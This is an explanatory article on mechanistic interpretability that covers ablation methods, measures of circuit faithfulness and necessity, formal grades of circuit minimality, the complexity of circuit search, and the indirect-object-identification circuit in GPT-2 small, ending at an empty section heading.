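# Ruling out trivial explanations in interpretability: minimality, necessity and description length

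## What a trivial explanation is and how ablation tests a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that produce it. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

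An explanation of a network's behaviour can be false, for example when a researcher attributes the behaviour to parts that play no role in it. It can also be true but uninformative. If a researcher claims that every part of the network matters, the explanation includes the whole network and so reproduces its behaviour perfectly, but readers learn nothing from it. To rule out such trivial explanations, researchers have proposed requiring that an explanation contain nothing superfluous, that each of its parts be necessary, or that it be short. What these requirements need to do depends on how researchers state and test explanations.

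### Graphs and circuits

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at a single position. Heads and MLP blocks read these vectors and add their output back to them, so any component can influence any later one. The model then converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

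We can draw all this as a computation graph, whose nodes are the components and whose edges are the routes along which values pass between them. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied language models of roughly two to four billion parameters. Their graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the nodes were single MLP neurons.

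A circuit is a part of the graph that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. Rai and colleagues give the example of two attention heads in a toy model that together continue repeated text. Suppose "Mr Dursley" has already occurred, the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text now reads "Mr D" again. The first head has recorded at the position of the earlier "urs" that the previous token was "D". The second head, at the new "D", finds that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. The explanation consists of these two nodes and the edge between them, and the claim is that nothing else in the model matters for this behaviour.

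### Three ways to remove a component

To check such a claim, researchers use ablation, which means replacing a component's output with another value and seeing what changes. The choice of replacement value matters a lot. For example, suppose an attention head outputs 9 when the prompt asks for the capital of France and 11 when it asks for the capital of Italy. A later component subtracts 10 and answers "Paris" if the result is negative and "Rome" if it is positive.

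Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0. The later component then computes −10 and the answer is "Paris" on every prompt, so the head looks unnecessary on French prompts and essential on Italian ones. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, 10. The later component then computes 0, which favors neither answer and reasonably represents a model that has lost the information about the country. Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input. On a French prompt, for example, the head's output becomes the Italian value, 11, and the answer changes to "Rome".

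Replacing the output with zero causes trouble here because the later component relies on the constant 10. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred mean ablation for this reason in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of one circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later nodes may rely on a component's average output as a hidden bias term. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice. But the mean can also be a value the network never produces. If a component's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their average lies at the centre, where there are no actual outputs. Resampling avoids this problem by using only values that occur. Averaging over many resampled inputs also differs from mean ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that it averages the effects of many replacements, whereas mean ablation averages the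 activations before replacing anything. If a component outputs −1 or +1 equally often and the next one squares it, mean ablation produces 0 and resampling always produces 1.

Both methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs and preserve whatever is constant, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). This helps isolate one task, but it also means that the choice of inputs partly determines what counts as relevant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of swapping activations between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and a prompt about the country Joe Biden leads. The swap exposes components that handle the leader's identity, but not a component that registers that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one. *Size-Matched Nulls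 Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs as choices that affect ablation results and that researchers often leave implicit.

### Four measures of a circuit

M is the full model and C is a circuit. To run C alone, a researcher ablates every node outside it. F(C) is the circuit's average score on the task, for instance the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and F(M) is the intact model's average score. M∖K is the model with the set of nodes K ablated. Wang and colleagues introduced this notation and two of the measures that follow.

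Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the model: |F(M) − F(C)| should be near zero. Sufficiency expresses much the same thing as a ratio, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as F(C)/F(M), with 1 as the ideal. Necessity turns the experiment round. The researcher ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and computes 1 − F(M∖C)/F(M), which is 1 when the behaviour disappears and 0 when nothing happens. (Usage varies. Some authors call a circuit faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary.)

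Completeness is the most demanding of the four measures. It requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same parts are removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C. When K is empty, this condition is faithfulness. When K is all of C, it is necessity, because the model without the circuit must then do about as badly as a model with everything ablated.

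Wang and colleagues use a toy model to explain why completeness is needed. The model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either of them does. C₁ alone is faithful, but it leaves out C₂. Removing C₁ from itself leaves nothing, while the model without C₁ still succeeds through C₂, so the completeness gap is as large as it can be.

High necessity is weak evidence on its own, since ablating any large set of components will hurt a model. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and count only the extra damage as necessity. Ablating most of their circuits did cause extra damage, but ablating the circuit of a different task caused nearly as much. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more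 than ablating other tasks' circuits. Many of the heads and MLP blocks in these circuits are needed for nearly everything the model does, so testing necessity on one task will not exclude them.

### Why the whole model passes

Suppose the proposed circuit is the entire model, C = M. Its faithfulness gap is F(M) − F(M) = 0, and its completeness gap is F(M∖K) − F(M∖K) = 0 for any set K. Its sufficiency is F(M)/F(M) = 1, and its necessity is also 1, provided that a model with every node ablated scores zero. Chang and Bergen (2025) note in an appendix to *Bigram Subnetworks* that the full model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

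The algebra uses no facts about the network, so it holds for every task, metric and kind of ablation. Faithfulness and completeness hold even for an untrained network. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance, so the whole model would score better on these four measures than almost any circuit researchers have found.

The toy model with two parallel circuits illustrates the difficulty. If we add 100 idle components whose ablation never changes anything, and score success as 1 and failure as 0, the four measures have the following values.

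| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁, C₂ and 50 idle components | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is the right answer, but the measures can't distinguish it from the two rows below. Only a further requirement can, and the obvious one is a limit on size. A limit would also make circuits more practical to test, because a full test of completeness checks every subset of the circuit, and a graph of 234 nodes has about 10⁷⁰ subsets. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) argues that a circuit's size determines which questions researchers can ask about it, so it treats size as a workable proxy for interpretability.

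### Five trivial explanations

A size limit easily rules out the whole-model explanation. Other trivial explanations are harder to detect, and some are very small.

The padded circuit, a correct circuit with irrelevant components added, is closest to the whole model. The third row of the table is an example. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined circuits published by other researchers and found padding in two of them. Removing 20% of the edges from either had little effect on how well it approximated the model. Chang and Bergen searched language models for a set of parameters that predicts the next token from the current token alone. Without a penalty on size, most searches kept about half of all the parameters, because nothing favored removing irrelevant ones. With a penalty, the set for the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B contained 0.17% of the parameters, and its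 correlation with the target predictions was still 0.959, compared with 0.987 without the penalty.

A lookup table lists the output for each input without describing a mechanism. For a network that adds two-digit numbers, a table of 8,100 rows gives every answer, so comparing outputs can't distinguish the table from a description of how the network carries the one. Counting components doesn't help, because the whole table can sit inside a single node. Counting rows helps when there are many possible inputs, but not for a function of two true-or-false variables, whose complete table has four rows and may be as short as any other explanation. And a network that has memorised the world's capitals may contain something like a table, so we can't reject every lookup table as an explanation.

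The restatement is even shorter, with only one step: the numbers go in, the network does what it does, and the sum comes out. As a graph, it is a single node labelled "the network". It is as faithful as the whole-model explanation and has fewer nodes than any real circuit, so a rule that favors fewer parts will select it first unless the rule also penalizes complexity inside the node.

The over-flexible mapping is a subtler case. Explaining a network as carrying out a certain algorithm requires a mapping between the two, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls an alignment. An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm a set of the network's internal variables and a function that translates their values. If the function is powerful enough, it can perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the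 network. Suppose a layer only stores the digits 3 and 4 side by side. A function that adds them will output 7, so the layer will appear to hold the sum even though the function did the addition. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, without limits on the translation, an alignment between a network and an algorithm always exists, and shows that flexible translations can be learned in practice even for networks that fail at the task.

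Someone who reads a model's internal states through even a simple map could easily mistake the map's own predictions for the model's. Chang and Bergen fitted a linear map from Pythia 1B's input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, to next-token predictions. The map's output had a correlation of 0.936 with predictions based on the current token, although none of the model's layers had processed the embeddings.

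### The opposite risk

Ablating each component by itself and discarding it if the behaviour survives would exclude all padding, but this rule can also discard a working mechanism. In the toy model, it discards every part of C₁, because C₂ still produces the behaviour, and every part of C₂ for the same reason, so no components remain.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the problem using logic gates. If a component fires only when both A and B do, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so ablation finds both. If the component fires when either A or B does, corrupting just one changes nothing, so ablation misses both. The reverse experiment, which restores one component at a time in a corrupted run, finds A and B in the second case but misses them in the first. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simple model that the effect of restoring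 a component and the effect of ablating it depend on different quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. In one of its constructions, patching in any single component can flip the output, but ablating any one of them moves the output only half as far as a flip requires.

Trained language models have this kind of redundancy. When a researcher disables the heads that normally do a job, backup heads take over, though they usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from *The Hydra Effect*, which leaves about 30% of the original head's contribution visible to ablation. A careful experimenter will often still notice the head but underestimate its contribution, and a threshold set slightly too high will exclude it.

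Requiring the smallest possible circuit has a similar drawback. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ranks several definitions of minimality by strength. Under the strongest, a circuit is minimal only if no smaller circuit is faithful. In the toy model, if faithfulness is the only other condition, C₁ or C₂ can qualify, but the two combined cannot.

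## Definitions of minimality and what each one lets through

The requirement that an explanation contain nothing superfluous is older than research on circuits. Theories of causation include it to keep irrelevant facts out of causes, and logicians use it to keep them out of the reasons for a classifier's decision. Both uses raise problems that recur when researchers apply the requirement to the inside of a neural network.

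### Precedents in causation theory and logic

An actual cause is the cause of one particular event, such as a forest fire on a given day. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use variables and equations to describe a situation, and give three conditions for a set of facts to be a cause of an outcome. The facts and the outcome must both have occurred (AC1). The outcome must depend on the facts; roughly, it would not have occurred had they been different, perhaps with some other variables held at chosen values (AC2). No smaller part of the set may satisfy both AC1 and AC2 (AC3). Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, explains that AC3 keeps irrelevant facts out of a cause. Without it, if a dropped cigarette caused a fire, the cigarette and a sneeze together would also count as a cause.

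The wording of AC2 determines what AC3 removes. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match in it, and either alone would burn it down. The original definition lets us imagine that the arsonist never dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause by itself. Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. The arsonist still drops the match, so removing the lightning changes nothing, and only the lightning and the match together count as a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) had shown that AC3 reduces every cause to a single fact under the original AC2 but not under a revised one. The toy model with two parallel circuits has the same structure as the forest fire. A smallest set of components that produces the behaviour contains one circuit, while a smallest set whose removal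 ends the behaviour must include parts of both.

AC3 also can't exclude a mistaken cause that is already small. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If AC2 required only dependence under some imagined circumstances, Billy's throw would count as a cause, because whether the bottle shatters depends on it when we imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. His throw is a single fact, so AC3 has nothing to remove. Halpern and Pearl had to restrict AC2 further to exclude it.

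In logic, the corresponding idea is the prime implicant. An implicant is a set of facts that guarantees a decision, and it is prime if no smaller part of it also guarantees that decision. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses prime implicants to explain a classifier that admits or rejects students based on four yes-or-no features. One student's poor entrance exam and poor grade average guarantee rejection whatever the other two features are. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives an example in which adding a third fact to a sufficient pair produces an implicant that isn't prime. One decision can have several prime implicants of different lengths, so a prime implicant need not be the shortest explanation.

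A prime implicant can also be trivial. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) describes classification tasks in which any feature is a sufficient explanation, so someone could choose explanations without considering the classifier. For example, if no two patients share a record number, fixing the number fixes the patient and therefore the diagnosis. The number alone is then a prime implicant for any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same diagnosis. The convention for what counts as prime also matters. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains image classifiers with prime implicants, counts any feature that guarantees the prediction by itself as prime. If the prediction for an input would be the same whatever the features were, every irrelevant feature would qualify.

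*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) likewise applies Halpern's 2015 definition, including AC3, to neural network predictions. These methods select parts of the input, whereas a circuit consists of parts of the network itself.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan, in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt the requirement to circuits. Their test, Φ, classifies any circuit as faithful or unfaithful. For example, Φ might require the circuit's output to stay within a set distance of the model's output on sampled inputs. Their four grades of minimality all require the circuit to pass Φ, but differ in what has to happen when components are missing.

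The running example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network combines the components' outputs by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs. Of the 64 subsets of the six components, 16 are faithful.

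| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Circuits that qualify | Largest of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks faithfulness | 16 | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks faithfulness | 8 | v₁ to v₅ |
| Subset-minimal | No proper subset of the circuit is faithful | 5 | Two components, such as v₂ and v₄ |
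| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network is smaller | 1 | v₁ |

The full model is already quasi-minimal, even though v₆ does nothing. Quasi-minimality requires only one component whose removal breaks the circuit, and removing v₁ makes the other components cancel to 0. The padded circuits from the earlier toy model also pass. For example, C₁ plus all 100 idle components is quasi-minimal because removing a working part of C₁ breaks it.

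Local minimality excludes v₆ and any other component that we can remove on its own without effect, but it still allows the circuit {v₁, …, v₅}. Hadad and colleagues present this circuit as only quasi-minimal, but it satisfies their definition of local minimality. For example, removing v₂ leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it, and the output becomes x₁ ⊕ x₂. Each of the five components looks essential when we remove it alone, and we have to remove v₂ and v₃ together to see that the circuit works without them.

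Subset-minimality requires that removing any group of components makes the circuit unfaithful. It rejects {v₁, v₂, v₃}, which contains the faithful circuit {v₁}, and accepts {v₂, v₄}, which computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and fails if either component is missing. Cardinal minimality also rejects {v₂, v₄}, because {v₁} is smaller. That rejection is harder to justify as a claim about the network, since v₁, v₂ and v₄ all feed into the output when the full network runs, so size is the only reason to prefer {v₁}.

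All four grades allow a restatement, or a lookup table inside a single node, because they don't limit what a node may contain.

### Searching for a minimal circuit

The simplest search is greedy. It starts with the full model and goes through the components once, deleting each one if the remaining circuit is still faithful. This takes one test per component. A single pass can miss deletions, because a component that the circuit needs early in the pass may become removable after later deletions. An exhaustive version repeats the pass until it can delete nothing more. The result is always locally minimal, but a graph with n components may require n + (n − 1) + … + 1 tests, or about n²/2.

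Binary search is much faster than greedy or exhaustive search. It puts the components in a fixed order and deletes the first half. If the remainder is faithful, it tries deleting a larger block from the front, and if not, a smaller one. It stops when deleting the next component would break the circuit, so the result is quasi-minimal. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of components. For a graph of 350,208 neurons, the largest that Li and Subramani used, binary search needs about 19 tests, greedy search 350,208, and exhaustive search up to 61 billion.

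On the XOR example, the greedy and exhaustive searches delete only v₆, whatever order they use, so they return five components when one would be enough. Binary search in numerical order first tries deleting v₁, v₂ and v₃ together, then v₁ alone. Both deletions break the circuit, so it returns the full model after two tests.

The whole model can also be locally minimal. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network that has one input x, between 0 and 1, and three hidden units. Two of the units compute ReLU(x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, and the third passes x on unchanged. The output node takes the first unit, subtracts the second and adds the third, which gives x. With zero ablation, removing the first or third unit changes the output to 0, and removing the second changes it to 2x. Exhaustive search therefore stops immediately and returns the whole network,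 although the third unit and the output node would be enough. The same happens however many cancelling pairs we add, so a locally minimal circuit can consist almost entirely of unnecessary units.

### Monotonicity and blocking sets

These searches fail because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the XOR example, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if this never happens, and prove that greedy search with a monotonic test always finds a subset-minimal circuit.

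To prove this, suppose the search returns a circuit C that contains a smaller faithful circuit C′. Pick a component that is in C but not in C′. The search kept this component, so the circuit at that step must have been unfaithful without it. But that circuit still contained all of C′ without the component, so by monotonicity it was faithful, which is a contradiction.

The same reasoning shows that local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent under a monotonic test. Quasi-minimality and cardinal minimality remain distinct. A quasi-minimal circuit can still contain an idle component, and if a model has two parallel circuits of three and five components, both are subset-minimal but only the three-component circuit is cardinally minimal.

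Whether a test is monotonic depends on how it handles ablation. Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for a test that requires the circuit to match the model on every input in some region, whatever values the ablated components take from inputs in that region or a larger one. When we add a component to the circuit, it takes only its true value, which the test had already covered. So a circuit that passes the test still passes after the addition.

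The proof also assumes that any mix of activations from different inputs could have come from a single input. Networks with duplicated components violate this assumption. In the XOR example, v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so no input sets one to 0 and the other to 1. If we ablate components by giving them their values on another input, it is still the case that {v₁} is faithful, because the ablated pairs cancel, and that {v₁, v₂} is unfaithful, because v₂ and v₃ now take their values from different inputs. Resampling from real inputs is therefore not enough to make a test monotonic.

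Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. A blocking set is a group of components such that a circuit containing none of them is always unfaithful. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, a group is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the full model makes the model fail the test. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit.

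For example, suppose C₁ consists of components a and b, C₂ consists of c and d, and either circuit suffices. To break the model we have to damage both circuits, so the smallest blocking sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The smallest sets that include a member of each blocking set are {a, b} and {c, d}, which are the two circuits.

Listing every blocking set is rarely practical, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on the size of every faithful circuit. Any faithful circuit must include a member of each set on the list, so it can't be smaller than the smallest collection that includes one from each. If that collection is itself faithful, it is a smallest possible circuit. If not, researchers can still use the bound to work out how far a circuit they have found could be from the minimum.

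### Results on small vision models

Hadad and colleagues tried these methods on four small vision networks. Three classify images, one each for small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth steers a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. In the first experiment, they ran greedy search with two tests. One test compared the circuit's output with the model's on a batch of three images. The other used a verifier, a program that can prove a property holds for every input in a region, to certify that the outputs stayed close on every slightly altered version of those images. They then checked how many circuits from the first search would also have passed the second test.

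| Dataset | Components in the model | Mean circuit size, sampled test | Share of those circuits that are robust | Mean circuit size, certified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The certified circuits are one to three components larger and robust by construction. Most of the smaller circuits stop matching the model after almost invisible changes to the image. So a circuit can be small because the explanation needs few components, or because the faithfulness test was lenient. Even at this scale, certification took about ten minutes per circuit on the digits and about fifty on CIFAR-10, compared with less than a second for the sampled test.

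The settings of the test affected circuit size even more than the choice between sampling and certification. In the digit network, raising the permitted change to each pixel from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons out of 34. Relaxing the permitted difference in output from 0.5 to 3 reduced the average from 22.0 to 12.3. In a second experiment, which certified circuits against varying values of the ablated components, a strict tolerance on CIFAR-10 left circuits with about 66 of the 72 filters. A researcher who reports that a circuit is minimal has to state these settings, because the same search can return about a third of a network or most of it depending on how they are set.

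The researchers tested the lower bound on 50 images of digits, looking for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some circuits found by greedy search matched the bound, so no smaller faithful circuit exists for those images. Binary search was faster but produced larger circuits. In one run, a circuit with no components passed the test because the settings were so permissive that the condition held vacuously. This empty circuit is minimal under the strongest definition even though it explains nothing, and the researchers excluded the run from their results.

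### Which searches are feasible

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard such searches are in the worst case. It treats each neuron in a multilayer perceptron as a component and classifies many versions of the problem by difficulty. No algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose solutions are easy to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still.

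| What the search must find | On one input | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A subset-minimal circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| A quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every faithful circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

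Their proof for the first row turns a known hard problem into a search for a circuit. Suppose we want to know whether a town contains four people who all know one another. We build a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, and one output neuron. A pair's neuron fires only if the neurons of both people do, and the output neuron fires only if at least six pair neurons do. If the town has at least six pairs of acquaintances, the full network outputs 1 when the input is on.

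A faithful circuit must therefore contain at least six pair neurons and the neurons of everyone in those pairs. Six pairs involve at least four people, and exactly four only if all of them know one another. So a faithful circuit with 12 neurons (the input, the output, six pairs and four people) exists exactly when the town contains four people who all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits could also quickly find such groups of any requested size, which is an NP-hard problem.

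The network in this proof has only four layers, so restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't help. Adolfi and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit is also hard to approximate in several standard senses, including getting within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum and finding the right answer with high probability.

Circuits that meet weaker requirements are feasible to find. On a single input, testing faithfulness takes one run of the circuit, so binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit quickly, and exhaustive search finds a locally minimal one in a number of runs that grows with the square of the network's size. Adolfi and colleagues also found a fast algorithm for a quasi-minimal version that patches in activations from another input instead of deleting neurons. They suggest this is why automated methods such as ACDC, which deletes one component at a time,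 often produce useful circuits with superfluous parts. Such methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain any number of components that do nothing.

### Testing one node at a time

Wang and colleagues used a different definition in their study of GPT-2 small. For every node v in the circuit C, there must be some set K of other nodes in the circuit such that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. This means that removing v must change the score F substantially, either in the full circuit or after some other nodes have been removed. Nodes that duplicate each other's work, such as the backup heads in that model, can pass this test because removing one of them matters once the others are gone.

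This definition excludes the simplest padding, which is a component that never makes a difference. But because K may be empty, a circuit passes whenever removing any single component changes the score substantially, so the definition also admits groups of components that cancel each other out. Niels and Iván gave an example in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Node A performs the task perfectly by itself. Two other nodes output the constants −1 and +1, and the output node adds all three values. The constants cancel, but deleting just one of them makes the sum wrong, and the score falls from 1 to 0.

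| Circuit | Score F | Faithful | Complete | Passes the node-by-node test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, −1, +1} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {A} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {A, −1} | 0 | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, the whole model satisfies all of Wang and colleagues' criteria, although two of its three nodes contribute nothing to the task. In the last row, deleting the node −1 from {A, −1} raises the score from 0 to 1. The definition uses only the size of the change, so a node that ruins the circuit counts as indispensable. That circuit is also incomplete by the formal definition, but removing a node can make it complete.

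Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should test every subset of nodes, not just single nodes. That would amount to requiring subset-minimality, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional node.

Their example assumes zero ablation, which Wang and colleagues avoided. Under mean ablation, a deleted constant keeps its value, so neither constant affects the score and the definition correctly rejects both. But the definition can still wrongly accept two cancelling nodes if they vary with the input. In the ReLU network above, replacing one of the paired units with its mean changes the output, while replacing both leaves it correct because the two means cancel.

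### Drawing the same network more finely

Niels and Iván also show that the result depends on how finely we draw the graph. Suppose we merge −1 and +1 into a single node, O, which always outputs 0. Removing O has no effect, whatever else we remove, so the full circuit {A, O} fails the test. If we split O back into −1 and +1, the full circuit passes, although the network and its computation haven't changed. The finer graph hides the superfluous parts here, though we might expect it to expose more of them.

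A finer graph can also have the opposite effect. Suppose we add a node Σ that sums the two constants before the result reaches the output. Removing Σ removes both constants and leaves the score at 1, so the circuit is no longer locally minimal. The post treats this as a failure of Wang and colleagues' test as well, but under their definition we can choose K = {−1}. Removing −1 lowers the score to 0, and removing Σ as well restores it to 1, so Σ passes.

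Halpern and Pearl accept a similar dependence in their theory of causation. A set of facts can be a cause in one model of a situation but not in a closely related one. They consider this useful because it shifts the argument to which model represents the situation better. Interpretability researchers can't settle on a graph so easily, because they often choose between heads, neurons and other units for convenience. Someone who wants a circuit to qualify as minimal can look for a way of dividing the network that makes it qualify.

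### How often these cases arise

All these counterexamples are networks that someone designed. They prove that a definition can admit the whole model or a heavily padded circuit, but they don't show how often trained language models contain groups of components that cancel. The vision experiments don't show this either, since the largest of those networks had 72 components and current verifiers still have serious difficulty with transformers. The hardness results concern the worst case, and Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They add that redundancy would make faithful circuits easier to find but would also leave more competing explanations.

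According to Barez and colleagues, circuits in practice are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. They note that components outside a circuit may handle unusual cases or make the computation more robust. If so, whether such a component is superfluous depends on which inputs the researcher tests.

Removing everything superfluous can also leave out something worth knowing, as Mueller (2024) illustrates in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because he would also have lived if it had never moved. A test that keeps only what the outcome depends on would remove the boulder, and the explanation would no longer show why the hiker ducked.

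Mueller found something similar by re-examining a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One feature in the circuit, a unit of activity that promotes the next item in a sequence, had no inputs, so the circuit didn't explain how the model computed it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the model's final prediction, and found a chain of earlier features missing from the original circuit. These features detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences, which explains how the model detects that a list is increasing. Mueller doesn't recommend keeping every such feature, since the graph would soon become too large to interpret.

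## Ablation and path patching on one language-model circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their criteria on a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model is tiny by current standards, but later researchers have re-examined the circuit many times, so we know a good deal about where the criteria work on it and where they fail.

### The task and the circuit

The task is indirect object identification. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats "John" and should be completed with "Mary". The score F is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, averaged over prompts from 15 templates. GPT-2 small scores 3.56 and ranks the correct name higher on 99.3% of prompts.

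To ablate a head, the researchers replace its output with its average output over sentences that use the same template but contain three different names, so no name repeats. Averaging over the original prompts would have removed less, because they all repeat a name and mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the prompts.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
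|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition from the previous token heads' records |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
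| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues report 28 heads in the abstract of the 2023 conference version but list 26 in the full text.

The count covers only attention heads. The researchers left every MLP block running when they tested the circuit, although ablating all the MLP blocks after the first lowers the model's score to −1.1. The explanation therefore includes every MLP block, as a whole-model explanation would, and the tests could not have revealed a superfluous one.

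### Path patching step by step

Ablating a head can show that it matters, but not which later components use its output. Path patching separates the routes from the head to those components. It needs a sender (one attention head), a receiver (an input to some later heads, or the final vector that the model turns into logits) and two prompts (the original and a copy with three unrelated names in place of the original ones). The procedure has four steps.

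1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the altered prompt and hold every other head at its original output. The MLP blocks recompute as usual.
3. Record the value that reaches the receiver in this run. With the other heads frozen, the sender's change can only have arrived directly or through MLP blocks.
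4. Run the model on the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and compare the score with the intact model's.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts and worked backwards from the end of the model. With the final vector as the receiver, patching the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) lowered the score sharply, while patching the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) raised it. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. They next used the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend, as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. They continued in this way until they reached the previous token heads.

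Path patching locates a component without showing what it computes. A head that contained a lookup table from names to answers would produce the same drop in score. The researchers therefore calculated from the name movers' weights what each head would write if it attended to a single name. The name itself was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that these three heads do copy names. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run similar checks on the duplicate token and induction heads.

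### How the circuit scores

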